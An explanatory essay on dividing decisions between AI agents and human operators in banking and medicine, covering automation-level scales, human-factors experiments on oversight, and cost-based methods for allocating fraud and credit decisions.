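# Dividing decisions between AI agents and human operators in finance and medicine

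## What is divided when a decision is shared with a machine

Function allocation means deciding which parts of a task a person does and which a machine does. Researchers studied this problem in safety-critical work such as air traffic control, and it now arises in banks and clinics because of AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps and has some choice in how it does so. It can prepare a decision, make it and carry it out, so the organisation using it has to decide what is left for people to do.

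A bank's decision about a possibly fraudulent payment has four stages that can be divided between people and machines: gathering information, analysing it, choosing, and acting. A customer asks her bank to send £8,000 to an account she has never paid before. Software collects the relevant facts: the amount, her usual payments, the phone that sent the instruction, and earlier complaints about the receiving account. A fraud model or an investigator uses these facts to estimate how likely it is that a criminal is behind the payment. A person or a program then chooses whether to release the money, refuse the payment, or hold it while the bank rings the customer. The payment system carries out the choice.

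Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in the textbook chapter *Automation*, call the same four functions acquisition, analysis, decision and action. They separate analysis from decision because analysis is only inference, whereas a decision also rests on assumptions about costs and values. Suppose a bank must choose whether to hold or release a payment that may be fraudulent. Let p be the probability of fraud, L the loss if the bank releases a fraudulent payment, and C the harm done by holding an honest one. If holding a fraudulent payment does no harm, the bank does better on average by holding whenever pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(L + C). With L at £8,000 and C at £200, the bank should hold any payment whose probability of fraud is above about 2.4%. If the delay might cost the customer a house purchase and C is £2,000, the threshold rises to 20%. A model can estimate p from past payments,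 but C depends on how much weight the bank gives to an honest customer's trouble. Whoever sets the threshold has therefore already made much of the decision, perhaps months earlier and without seeing the payment.

### Where the person stands

Sheldon Mills led a review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. The review, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), found that firms using AI were "broadly keeping humans in the loop". That phrase could describe at least four ways of handling the £8,000 payment.

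| Arrangement | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool | Machine | Person | Person | Person |
| Scored alert | Machine | Machine | Person | Person |
| Approval | Machine | Machine | Machine proposes, person authorises | Machine |
| Monitoring | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine, unless a person stops it |

Each arrangement has a human operator, who works with or supervises the system. Under approval, the operator is an approver, who must authorise a step before the system carries it out. Under monitoring, the operator is an observer, who watches the system act without prior approval and can stop it. Researchers have built formal scales for ordering such arrangements, one with ten levels. Mills sorts the human's part into five roles.

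The scored alert involves less human choice than it seems to. An investigator decides only on the payments that the model has flagged. Every other payment goes out on the model's analysis alone, including any fraud that the model scores as harmless. How much the investigator's judgement can achieve therefore depends on deferral, the system's handing of a particular case to a person.

An approver's consent can also mean very little. Mills warns that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or accept the model's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. If an approver has ten seconds for each payment and sees only a score and a button, the machine in practice makes the decision, even if the bank's procedures assign it to the approver.

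Actions also differ in how easily they can be reversed. A bank can release a held payment an hour later, but it often cannot recover money it has sent. It might sensibly let the machine hold payments on its own but require a person to release them, so that two actions within the same stage would be allocated differently. Mills expects retail finance to move broadly in this direction, with more automation for routine, easily reversed tasks and stronger controls for actions that are high in value or matter a good deal to the customer.

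### Doing the task, having authority over it, answering for it

Suppose an agent releases the £8,000 to a thief. The agent did the task, but a fraud manager had authority over it, since she could have changed the threshold or switched the agent off. The bank has to answer to the customer, and one of its executives may have to answer to the regulator. When a clerk handled the whole payment, the task and the authority over it stayed with the clerk and the clerk's manager. With an agent, they can be split between departments or companies. The company that supplied the agent is the provider, and the bank, which uses it in its own work, is the deployer. The mistake may have begun with the provider, even though the customer has never heard of that company.

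Authority is the easiest of the three to lose without noticing. Common strategies for allocating tasks may fail to leave a human with final control, which Hornbæk and colleagues call the "authority problem". A person monitoring thousands of payments an hour has the authority to stop any of them, but she cannot stop a payment she learns about only after it has been made, even though she may still have to answer for it.

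There is no general agreement on who should be held responsible. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators around the world. Among the regulators, 38% placed primary responsibility on the regulated financial firm. Only 18% of the financial firms and 16% of the vendors did so, and both groups more often preferred to settle responsibility case by case. That preference is understandable, but it means a bank finds out who pays only after the money has been lost.

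The British position is firmer. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told Reuters that the regulator would apply its existing rules to agents, including the senior managers regime, which it will use to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Mills agrees that the regime still applies and adds that firms remain responsible for their services when they rely on another company's model. He also expects accountability to become harder to trace as models change. In medicine, a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA) found that clear liability frameworks came first among the regulatory actions physicians considered essential to trust in AI, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles Since 2023* (2026).

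### How an AI agent differs from earlier automation

An older fraud control might hold any first payment above £5,000 to an account that the customer added within the past day. Somebody wrote that rule, anyone at the bank can read it, and the same payment gets the same treatment until somebody rewrites it. Banks have also long used machine-learning models for narrow jobs such as scoring card transactions. Mills says that many of these earlier systems had well-defined tasks and behaved predictably once in use.

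According to Mills, a genuine agentic system works out its own approach to a task, picks its tools and judges when to bring in a person. For the £8,000 payment, it might search for complaints about the receiving account and then ask an investigator. For a similar payment the next day, it might find a matching invoice in the customer's messages to the bank and release the money. The two payments belong in different rows of the table above because of the agent's choices, without anyone at the bank having assigned them. When the agent decides when to consult a person, part of the function allocation happens while the system is running.

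Its behaviour is also learned rather than written out. Developers train the model on many examples, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit, and the result contains no line that a fraud manager could read to learn what happens to payments above £5,000. She has to run the system to find out. Without a rule to read, people who work with learned systems look for other information about them. Hornbæk and colleagues describe a study in which Cai and others interviewed 21 pathologists who used a neural network to help diagnose prostate cancer. The pathologists needed to know more about the network's strengths and limits, and wanted to know what its makers had designed it for and what data they had trained it on.

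An AI agent can act differently on two runs of an identical case. Most current agents run on language models, which usually pick each word at random from a weighted set of candidates, so the runs can diverge early and end in different actions. Mills notes that answers to similar questions can also differ, particularly when the wording, context or settings vary. This hardly matters when drafting a letter, but a bank that held one customer's payment and released another's may have to show why it treated them differently, and random variation in the model's output is a poor explanation.

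Finally, a supplier can change the system. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of financial firms used internal workflows built on external foundation models, which are large general-purpose models trained by a few companies. The Bank of England and the FCA asked UK financial firms in 2026 how well they understood such third-party systems. According to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, only 24% of firms said they understood them in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. The article adds that a faulty update from one supplier could affect many institutions at once. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) likewise warns that shared technologies and providers are deepening the connections between financial firms.

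A bank can take on some of these difficulties without changing who does what. Mills distinguishes autonomy from automation, noting that adding AI to a loan assessment that was already automatic leaves the human's role unchanged. The same holds when a learned model replaces a fraud rule. Every cell of the table stays the same, but the bank can no longer check the control by reading it and has to test it instead.

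### Updates and drift

A learned system can go wrong over time in two ways that call for different remedies. A model update changes the model or its settings and can alter its behaviour on the same input, so the bank might release a payment on Tuesday that it would have held on Monday. Drift is a loss of performance because the world or the data changed while the model did not. For example, the bank might treat payments as it always did but miss thieves who have switched to smaller sums or new excuses.

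A bank can tell whether its system or the fraud has changed if it keeps old cases. Suppose it stores 1,000 payments from January, 50 of which turned out to be fraudulent, and the system held 45 of those 50. In June the bank runs the stored payments through the system again. If the system now holds only 38 of the 50, the system has changed. If it still holds 45 but catches only 30 of every 50 frauds among June's payments, the fraud has probably changed. Because an agent's outputs vary from run to run, the bank has to repeat the test often enough to know how much the count varies when the system has not changed.

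Some newer models make this distinction less clear because they keep learning from new data after deployment. Mills points out that they could respond sooner to new fraud patterns but are harder to test and audit. Under the definitions above, each change from this learning is a model update, even though nobody announces it.

None of this helps a firm that does not check its systems. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that in the same UK survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and only around half reported periodic reviews of their systems.

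### Why finance and medicine

Errors in both fields can do serious harm, and some are irreversible. A sent payment may be unrecoverable, and a tumour missed for months may no longer be treatable. In both fields, the law also places duties on particular people, such as the licensed doctor or the approved senior manager, and those duties remain when a machine does the work. Mistakes can also take a long time to show. A borrower may default a year after the loan, and a missed cancer may be found only at the next examination. Until then the mistake is a silent failure, a wrong output that raises no alarm and looks correct. When a bank decides whether to hold a payment, only one kind of mistake is silent. An honest customer whose payment is held will complain within the hour, but a defrauded customer may notice nothing for weeks, so a bank that judges its system by complaints will mostly learn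 about the payments it was wrong to hold.

Financial firms commonly use AI agents but seldom give them broad autonomy. Of the 105 UK firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, DIGIT reports, but only 2% had broadly autonomous ones that start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within the coming year, for sensitive actions such as initiating payments or executing trades. By contrast, the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The surveys probably differ largely because "autonomy" can mean anything from acting within fixed rules, as agents did at 46% of the UK firms, to acting almost alone.

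Medicine is further behind with agents, though not with AI in general. The AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of US physicians surveyed used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023, most commonly to summarise research and write up care. The best figures for agents are almost a year old. Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare's agentic AI readiness* describes research published in January 2026 in which 43% of respondents from US healthcare organisations reported piloting or testing agents and 3% had them in live workflows. The 3% is more believable because Microsoft sells such systems and has little reason to understate demand.

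### Four questions for every case

A trading loss and an overlooked infection have little in common on the surface. Four questions make them comparable:

1. Who did each stage of the decision? The answer has to describe what people and machines actually did, which may differ from the procedure on paper.
2. What changed the system's behaviour? It may have been a model update, a new setting or a change in the surrounding world, and sometimes nothing changed and the fault was there from the start.
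3. How did the failure come to light? A monitor may have caught it, or a customer, or an outside researcher years later.
4. Who answered for it? This may be someone other than the person who had the authority to prevent it, and other than the party whose component failed.

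## The ten-level scale and the four-stage model

The best-known scale for function allocation came out of undersea work. In the 1970s commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate, and divers in general were close to the maximum safe depth. The alternative was a teleoperator, a vehicle with cameras and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. Its arms were clumsy, its cameras worked poorly in murky water, and its link to the surface added noise and delay. No robot of the time could do the work alone. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control such vehicles at different degrees of automation when they search the seabed, recover objects or handle equipment.

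In a shared-control system then under development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the operator chose the job and the computer did a short, well-defined part of it. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed a mechanical arm on the nut and recorded its position. The computer then gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the pull met resistance, the nut was still on the thread, and the computer turned it again. Once the nut came free, the computer handed control back to the operator, who could also take over at any time by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button.

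Sheridan and Verplank arranged the possible divisions of work on a ten-level scale. The wording most people now use dates from 2000. The table paraphrases it from *Automation*, using the £8,000 payment as the example.

| Level | What the machine does | The £8,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | An investigator decides alone |
| 2 | Offers every option | Software lists release, hold, refuse and ring the customer |
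| 3 | Narrows the options | Software leaves only release and ring the customer |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Software recommends release |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Software releases the money once the investigator agrees |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | Software releases the money after ten minutes if nobody stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Software releases the money and notifies the investigator |
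| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The investigator has to ask what happened |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person | The investigator hears only if the software judges it worthwhile |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The investigator has no part in it |

From level 7 upwards, the machine acts first, and the levels differ mainly in how much the person is told afterwards. The scale therefore combines who makes the decision with who finds out about it. Finding out matters a good deal to a bank, which may still recover money lost to a mistake if somebody learns of it within the hour.

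### From approval to veto

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when nobody answers. At level 5 the payment waits until a person approves it, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless a person vetoes it. The two arrangements can give identical results on a quiet day, when somebody looks at every case, but the results differ when that person is busy, asleep or looking at another screen.

Suppose the software proposes to release 1,000 payments, of which 10 are fraudulent, and the investigator has time to examine a random half of them. She stops 80% of the frauds she examines and no honest payments, so on average she examines five frauds, stops four and misses one. At level 5 the bank loses money on that one fraud, while the 500 payments she didn't examine, 495 honest and five fraudulent, wait in a queue. At level 6 those 500 payments are released too, so there is no queue but the bank pays out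 on six frauds.

In general, if she examines a share r of the cases and catches a share d of the frauds among them, the share of frauds that gets through is r(1 − d) under approval and 1 − rd under a veto. The difference is 1 − r, the share of cases she never reaches. Approval loses this advantage if she clears the queue by approving every case unread, because r is then 1 and d is 0, and every fraud gets through under either arrangement.

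Requiring human approval is not always the safer default. *Automation* gives the example of a system that takes control of an aircraft to avoid hitting the ground if the pilot fails to act. A pilot who has lost consciousness cannot approve anything, so a system that waited for approval would not prevent the crash. The designer has to consider whether acting or not acting would be worse when nobody responds.

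### A level for each stage

The ten levels concern choosing and acting. Two systems at level 4 can both recommend a single option when one has only looked up the customer's last payment and the other has searched a year of the customer's messages and decided which ones the investigator should see. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) accounts for this difference by giving each of four stages its own level. The stages follow a simple account of how a person senses information, interprets it, decides and responds.

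Examples in *Automation* show how the level of automation can vary within a stage. At the gathering stage, a machine with little automation might turn a radar to keep a target in view, while a more automated one ranks or highlights what it finds. At the analysis stage, a simple system extends a trend in a factory's output, while a more advanced one combines many readings into a single picture. The ten-level scale applies to the choosing stage. At the acting stage, the level depends on how much of the physical or clerical work the machine does.

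Consider a hospital that wants to automate insulin for patients with diabetes. One possible design has this profile:

| Stage | The machine's part | The nurse's part | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | A sensor measures glucose every five minutes | Checks the sensor once a shift | High |
| Analysing | Software forecasts glucose for the next two hours | Reads the forecast | High |
| Choosing | Software proposes one dose | Approves or refuses it | 5 of 10 |
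| Acting | A pump delivers the approved dose | Responds to alarms | High |

A manager who described this system only as "level 5" would leave out most of what had changed on the ward.

Parasuraman and colleagues include a procedure for testing such a design. It begins with the effect on the person, whereas other methods compare the abilities of people and machines or calculate the cost of each arrangement. The primary criteria are mental workload, situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next), complacency and loss of skill. The secondary criteria include the automation's reliability and the consequences of its decisions and actions. If the design does poorly on any criterion, the designer changes a level and tests again.

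On the ward, workload falls because nobody has to take a blood sample every hour. Situation awareness may fall too, because the sensor removes the visits during which a nurse would also see that the patient was sweating or had left lunch untouched. The designer could restore some of this awareness by requiring the nurse to record the patient's last meal before the proposed dose appears. Complacency is harder to prevent through design, since after 200 sensible proposals a nurse can start approving doses without checking them. A newly qualified nurse may also never learn to work out a dose.

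The designer turns to the secondary criteria only after that. If the sensor reads too high, the software will propose too much insulin, which can kill within hours, whereas an hour with too little rarely does much harm. The hospital might therefore let the pump stop insulin by itself at level 7 but require approval for every increase, much as a bank might automate holds but not releases. This arrangement uses two levels of choosing, which the four-row profile cannot show.

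The order of the tests matters because a designer who started with reliability would tend to automate whatever worked in trials and find out afterwards how it affected nurses. If the system uses machine learning, the hospital also has to repeat the reliability test after every model update.

### What automation leaves to people

Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied the operators of industrial processes, explained in 1983 why the effect on people deserves so much attention. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, whether or not those tasks suit a person. The operator also has to watch the machine, which is exhausting, and take over on the rare occasions when it fails, with little recent practice at the task. Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that a machine meant to reduce the need for skilled people leaves them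 work that requires more training than before.

*Automation* adds that the person becomes more important as a design approaches full automation, because the machine's errors may go uncorrected until she intervenes.

The same thing could happen in a fraud department. Suppose an investigator used to settle 200 cases a day, most of them easy, and learned from the easy ones what an ordinary house purchase looks like. An AI agent now settles 190 and passes her the hardest ten. She may manage well for years on what she learned before the bank used the agent. A recruit who has only ever seen hard cases lacks that experience, and the bank may not notice the gap until the agent stops working and people have to settle all 200 cases again. The bank could send some easy cases to people for practice, but it would lose some of the savings that justified buying the agent.

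Staff are also in an awkward position if the bank installed the agent because it judges payments better than they do, since they then have to tell when it is wrong.

### What 18 experiments found

If Bainbridge was right, more automation should give better results while the machine works and worse ones when it fails. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues looked for that pattern in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They called it the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. In a later reply to critics, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain that, to be included, each experiment had to vary the degree of automation and measure performance on the automated task. It also had to measure either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness before one. Automation has a higher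 degree if it has a higher level within a stage or extends to a later stage.

The researchers worked with ranks because few of the experiments reported effect sizes in a form they could average. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, then ranked the results, treating statistically insignificant differences as ties. Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree. It is +1 if the result rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and around 0 if there is no consistent direction.

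| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures describe how consistently a measure moved in one direction, not how much it changed, so −0.34 does not mean a 34% loss in performance. The evidence is firmest for the routine benefit. It is much weaker for workload, where the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Reported workload fell with automation in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four.

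The trade-off looked far steeper where automation moved from analysing the situation to choosing the action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for taking over. The researchers argued that people who choose actions themselves stay familiar with the situation, so they can take over more easily. They advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and acting wherever a difficult takeover would be a serious problem. They also rejected the rule that a medium degree of automation is best, since they found no point below which extra automation was free of risk.

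The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of those six experiments measured takeovers, and members of the meta-analysis team had run both.

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested the same boundary with many more people, giving 204 students a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students judged whether the aircraft would come too close and moved one if so. For the other half, the automation resolved the conflicts itself. It missed the same six of 30 conflicts in both groups, and the students who had only the highlighting resolved those six faster.

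Students also caught fewer of the conflicts the automation missed when they reported more fatigue or a heavier workload than usual for them. They caught more when they reported more trust in the automation than usual, though trust might be expected to make people careless. An earlier experiment by the same researchers found that rising trust slowed people down, so the effect of trust is not settled.

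### The challenge from control rooms

Students with an hour's training are poor stand-ins for nurses or fraud investigators. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that only four of the 18 pooled experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Automation improved routine performance in one of the four, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured what happened when people had to take over, and it found no effect. The meta-analysis therefore contains almost no evidence about how professionals cope when automation fails.

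*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment. Licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator carried out realistic procedures, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected changes in workload and in performance during failures did not appear.

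Another experiment, in a French simulator, does not clearly support either side. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed its data and found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on failure performance, awareness or workload. The experiment could have missed an effect either because most of the participants were engineers who worked alone or because nobody required them to use the automated procedures.

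Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment with licensed crews had not tested their claim, and one of their points is hard to rebut. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the computer system that helped the crew follow procedures kept working. The more a working aid does, the more useful one would expect it to be in an emergency. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself breaks down or gives bad advice. In a hospital, the experiment would be like a patient's glucose dropping while the insulin software is working. The lumberjack effect would be relevant if the glucose dropped because the software had misread the sensor.

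They also objected that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether that half of the trade-off existed. They added that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a real decline. They also criticized the awareness measure because it was based on operators' answers about which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

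Jamieson and Skraaning had defended the measure by saying that it picked up differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment at the same laboratory. That shows it measures something, though perhaps not how well operators understand the plant's current state. Their slides, which appear to describe the same experiment, also include a borderline result for awareness (p = 0.05) and a clearer one for the operators' own ratings. Operators reported more difficulty carrying out the procedures with more automation, which is consistent with the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight, and it is odd to ask professionals for their opinions on this question and then set them aside.

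Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for nuclear plants and found that a high level of automation improved performance and reduced workload but also reduced situation awareness. The two sets of nuclear experiments therefore had different results for awareness, possibly because their measures, tasks or participants' training differed. Crews may also have protection that a student working alone lacks, because one member can notice what another has missed.

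Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex work. The experiment with air traffic controllers, in which automation brought neither the benefit nor the drawback, may still be the closest thing to a fair test with professionals. A hospital would do better to make its insulin software fail in a simulation and watch what its nurses do than to assume from this evidence that they will cope with a real failure.

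### Should designers use levels at all?

Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that levels describe real work. In a 1998 simulator study, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce those classifications from records of which automatic devices had run, for how long, and how often operators had stepped in. They could get almost any classification, depending on the formula they used. This problem is more basic than a failed prediction, because if researchers cannot establish the level of automation in a realistic task, they cannot test any theory about its effects there.

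Some industries reached a similar view from experience. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on several airlines that had begun with rigid definitions of automation levels. Pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management system on and off in different combinations, and several of the airlines concluded that these combinations did not fit a single ordered scale. They changed their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 drilling industry workshop, a speaker asked whether anyone present found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

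The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, recommended in 2012 that the department abandon levels of autonomy. It was concerned that levels direct attention to the computer, although the result depends on how the computer and its operator work together.

The meta-analysis acknowledges that the ordering cannot rank some pairs of systems. Suppose one insulin system analyses readings with great sophistication but leaves every dose to a doctor, while another does little analysis but offers a short list of doses. The first has a higher level of automation at an earlier stage, and the second has a lower level at a later stage. Without a common unit for levels and stages, nobody can say which is more automated. None of the 18 experiments compared such a pair, but a hospital choosing between two products could easily have to.

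Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to the idea that people must lose control as automation increases. He holds that a design can have a great deal of both automation and human control, a position that *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) sets beside the four-stage model. He has long held this view. In a 1997 debate that *Automation* recounts, he argued that people should be able to predict what software will do and feel in charge of it. His opponent, Pattie Maes, argued for agents that notice things and act on a user's behalf without prompting. By the end, both agreed that users should be able to control such agents directly.

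To illustrate the objection, suppose two banks both use software that releases payments and then notifies an investigator, which puts them both at level 7. Their staff can still have very different amounts of control. At one bank, the fraud manager can set the threshold, preview its effect on last month's payments and suspend the system within seconds. At the other, the supplier sets the threshold and the manager has to file a request to change it.

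A defender of the scale can answer that a level belongs to a single decision. Releasing this payment is at level 7 in both banks, but setting the threshold is at level 1 in the first bank and is not the manager's decision in the second. That is a good answer, but a defender who gives it can no longer sum up a whole system in one number, and such summaries are much of what Shneiderman objects to. Having the controls is also not enough. Zheng and colleagues argue that human approval is substantive only if the approver can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation. The first bank's manager would fail that test if she could move the threshold but could not find out which customers it affected.

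David Kaber, a human factors researcher, has made the most practical case for keeping levels. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he finds them handy, thinks finer distinctions would improve their predictions, and is reluctant to discard them before there is a replacement. He also points to the levels that the engineering body SAE has adopted for automated driving. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that decades of unreliable predictions are reason enough to consider abandoning levels, and that the SAE levels leave out emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though both intervene in driving.

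Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model can address some of Kaber's concerns about using it in design. NASA training slides use one such simplification, which reduces the four stages to two, one for assessing the situation and one for deciding and acting. The slides also recommend transparency, which can reduce the effect of a failure by supporting situation awareness.

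Demand for scales has survived the criticism, and AI agents now have their own scale with five roles. Much of the dispute is about whether levels can predict how people will perform. The critics have the stronger case for skilled professional work, where the evidence is thin and contradictory. Levels can still describe what a system will do, which doesn't depend on any experiment. For example, an auditor who learns that a bank's software releases payments at level 6 knows that the money will go out if nobody intervenes.

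## Four allocation methods applied to small-business credit

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes an "AI Approver Assistant" in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). A medium-sized regional bank built the assistant for lending to small and medium-sized businesses. It uses generative AI to extract figures from a company's financial documents, draft a written account of its creditworthiness and point out possible risks. It extracted financial data with over 80% accuracy, and credit approvers rated more than 70% of what it generated as valuable reference material. A preliminary credit proposal now takes 15 minutes instead of more than a day. In every test case, the assistant did as well as manual review at finding inconsistent data and possible signs of fraud.

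A human approver still decides whether to lend, though the case study does not describe what she has to check first. If the accuracy figure means that about four figures in five are right, a proposal built on 20 figures contains three or four errors. Suppose a bakery wants a loan for a second shop. It has £60,000 a year available for debt payments, which would total £50,000 with the new loan. Its debt coverage ratio is 60,000/50,000, or 1.2, which might just meet the bank's minimum. If the assistant overlooked a £10,000-a-year lease on an oven, the true ratio is 1.0 and the bakery has nothing to spare. The approver would find this omission harder to notice than a wrong figure, because the lease does not appear in the proposal.

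The stage-and-level procedure would begin with the approver's workload and awareness. Four other methods begin with different considerations, and they do not all assign the bakery's application to the same party.

### Fitts's list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, generalising from particular cases, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force precisely, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly, calculating, and doing many things at once. A designer who uses the list assigns each subtask to whichever party is better at it. Engineers nicknamed the approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines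 are better at".

Extracting the bakery's figures is repetitive and working out its debt coverage is calculation, so both go to the machine. Deciding whether the owner can run two shops takes judgement, so it goes to a person. The draft narrative is harder to assign. In 1951, writing it and recalling a similar old loan would clearly have been work for a person, but software can now do both. A model update can also move a subtask from either column to the other. A bank that wanted to use the list would have to write its own version, based on tests on its own loans, and revise it after every update.

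It would also need to know how well its staff perform. Fitts's team recognised that someone would have to collect such data, but according to Jamieson and Skraaning, the researcher Price found nearly 35 years later that allocation methods still assumed the data would exist. The FSB's case study gives the assistant's extraction accuracy but no figure for the people who used to do the job. If they got 95% of the figures right, extraction should be assigned to people instead, at least for accuracy.

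Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, objected more fundamentally that the list treats a machine as a substitute for a person, as if the rest of the work stayed the same. They argued that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, and that no list of who does what can capture these changes. They thought the more pressing question was how to make people and machines work well together.

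In the bakery's application, for example, an analyst who spent a day on the accounts might have noticed, while copying out the figures, that flour purchases had risen much faster than sales. Nobody had assigned her to notice this, so it isn't on any list of subtasks, and it no longer happens when the assistant takes over the copying. The approver, who used to question an analyst who knew the accounts, now checks a fluent document written by the assistant, which she cannot question in the same way.

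Thomas Sheridan, who co-developed the ten-level scale, wanted to stop comparing people with machines but keep the facts about what each does best, because the two complement each other. That seems the right way to use Fitts's list today. The bank can use it to draft an allocation, but then has to find out what else that allocation changes.

### Expected cost

In 2000 Sheridan and Parasuraman replaced general strengths with error rates and costs. Their paper, *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, treats the choice as a detection problem: each party can miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and the better party is the one whose mistakes cost less on average. In lending, a miss is a bad loan that the bank approves and a false alarm is a good loan that it refuses. With the cost of handling an application added, the expected cost of using either party is:

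cost = p × m × M + (1 − p) × f × F + h

Here p is the share of applications that would become bad loans, m and f are the party's miss and false-alarm rates, M and F are the costs of a miss and a false alarm, and h is the handling cost. The following figures are invented and assume that 4% of applications would become bad loans, a miss costs £50,000 and a false alarm costs £2,000.

| | Software | Person |
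|---|---|---|
| Bad loans missed | 20% | 25% |
| Good loans refused | 8% | 5% |
| Cost of misses per application | £400 | £500 |
| Cost of false alarms per application | £154 | £96 |
| Handling cost per application | £5 | £150 |
| Total per application | £559 | £746 |

The software costs £187 less than the person, but £145 of that comes from lower handling costs and only £42 from better decisions. The result also depends on F, the cost the bank assigns to refusing a good customer. If F is above about £8,500, the person costs less, because she refuses fewer good loans. A bank that counts only its own lost interest will set F lower than one that also counts the harm to an applicant whose bakery can't open.

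A model update can also reverse the choice by raising the software's miss rate. The software is cheaper than the person until that rate passes about 29%. At 30%, it costs £759 per application, £13 more than the person. Undoing the update is then better than handing the work back to people, because it would save £200 per application instead of £13.

The bank first has to notice that something has changed. Suppose it knows the old miss rate was 20% and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The usual sample-size formula for a two-sided test gives:

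n = (1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7))² / 0.1² ≈ 137

That is 137 bad loans. Since only 4% of applications lead to a bad loan, the bank needs about 3,400 applications to observe that many. At 100 applications a month, this takes nearly three years, plus the time it takes for the last loans to go bad, and the extra misses cost about £680,000 in the meantime. These estimates are optimistic, because the bank never learns how the loans it refused would have turned out.

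The lender can avoid most of the wait by running 137 old bad loans through the updated software, which takes an afternoon. It still has to watch how new loans perform, because old loans cannot reveal drift.

So far we have compared software alone with a person alone, but the bank in the FSB's case study uses both. Sheridan and Parasuraman's method can also compare different modes of automation. Suppose the software and the approver each judge every application, and the bank refuses a loan if either objects. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss only 5% of bad loans (20% × 25%), but together they refuse 12.6% of good ones. The total is £497, less than for either alone.

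It is generous to assume that the approver's errors are independent of the software's, because she has just read its favourable account of the bakery. Independence implies that she catches 75% of the bad loans the software misses. On these figures, with false alarms unchanged, her review saves the bank money only if she catches at least 60%.

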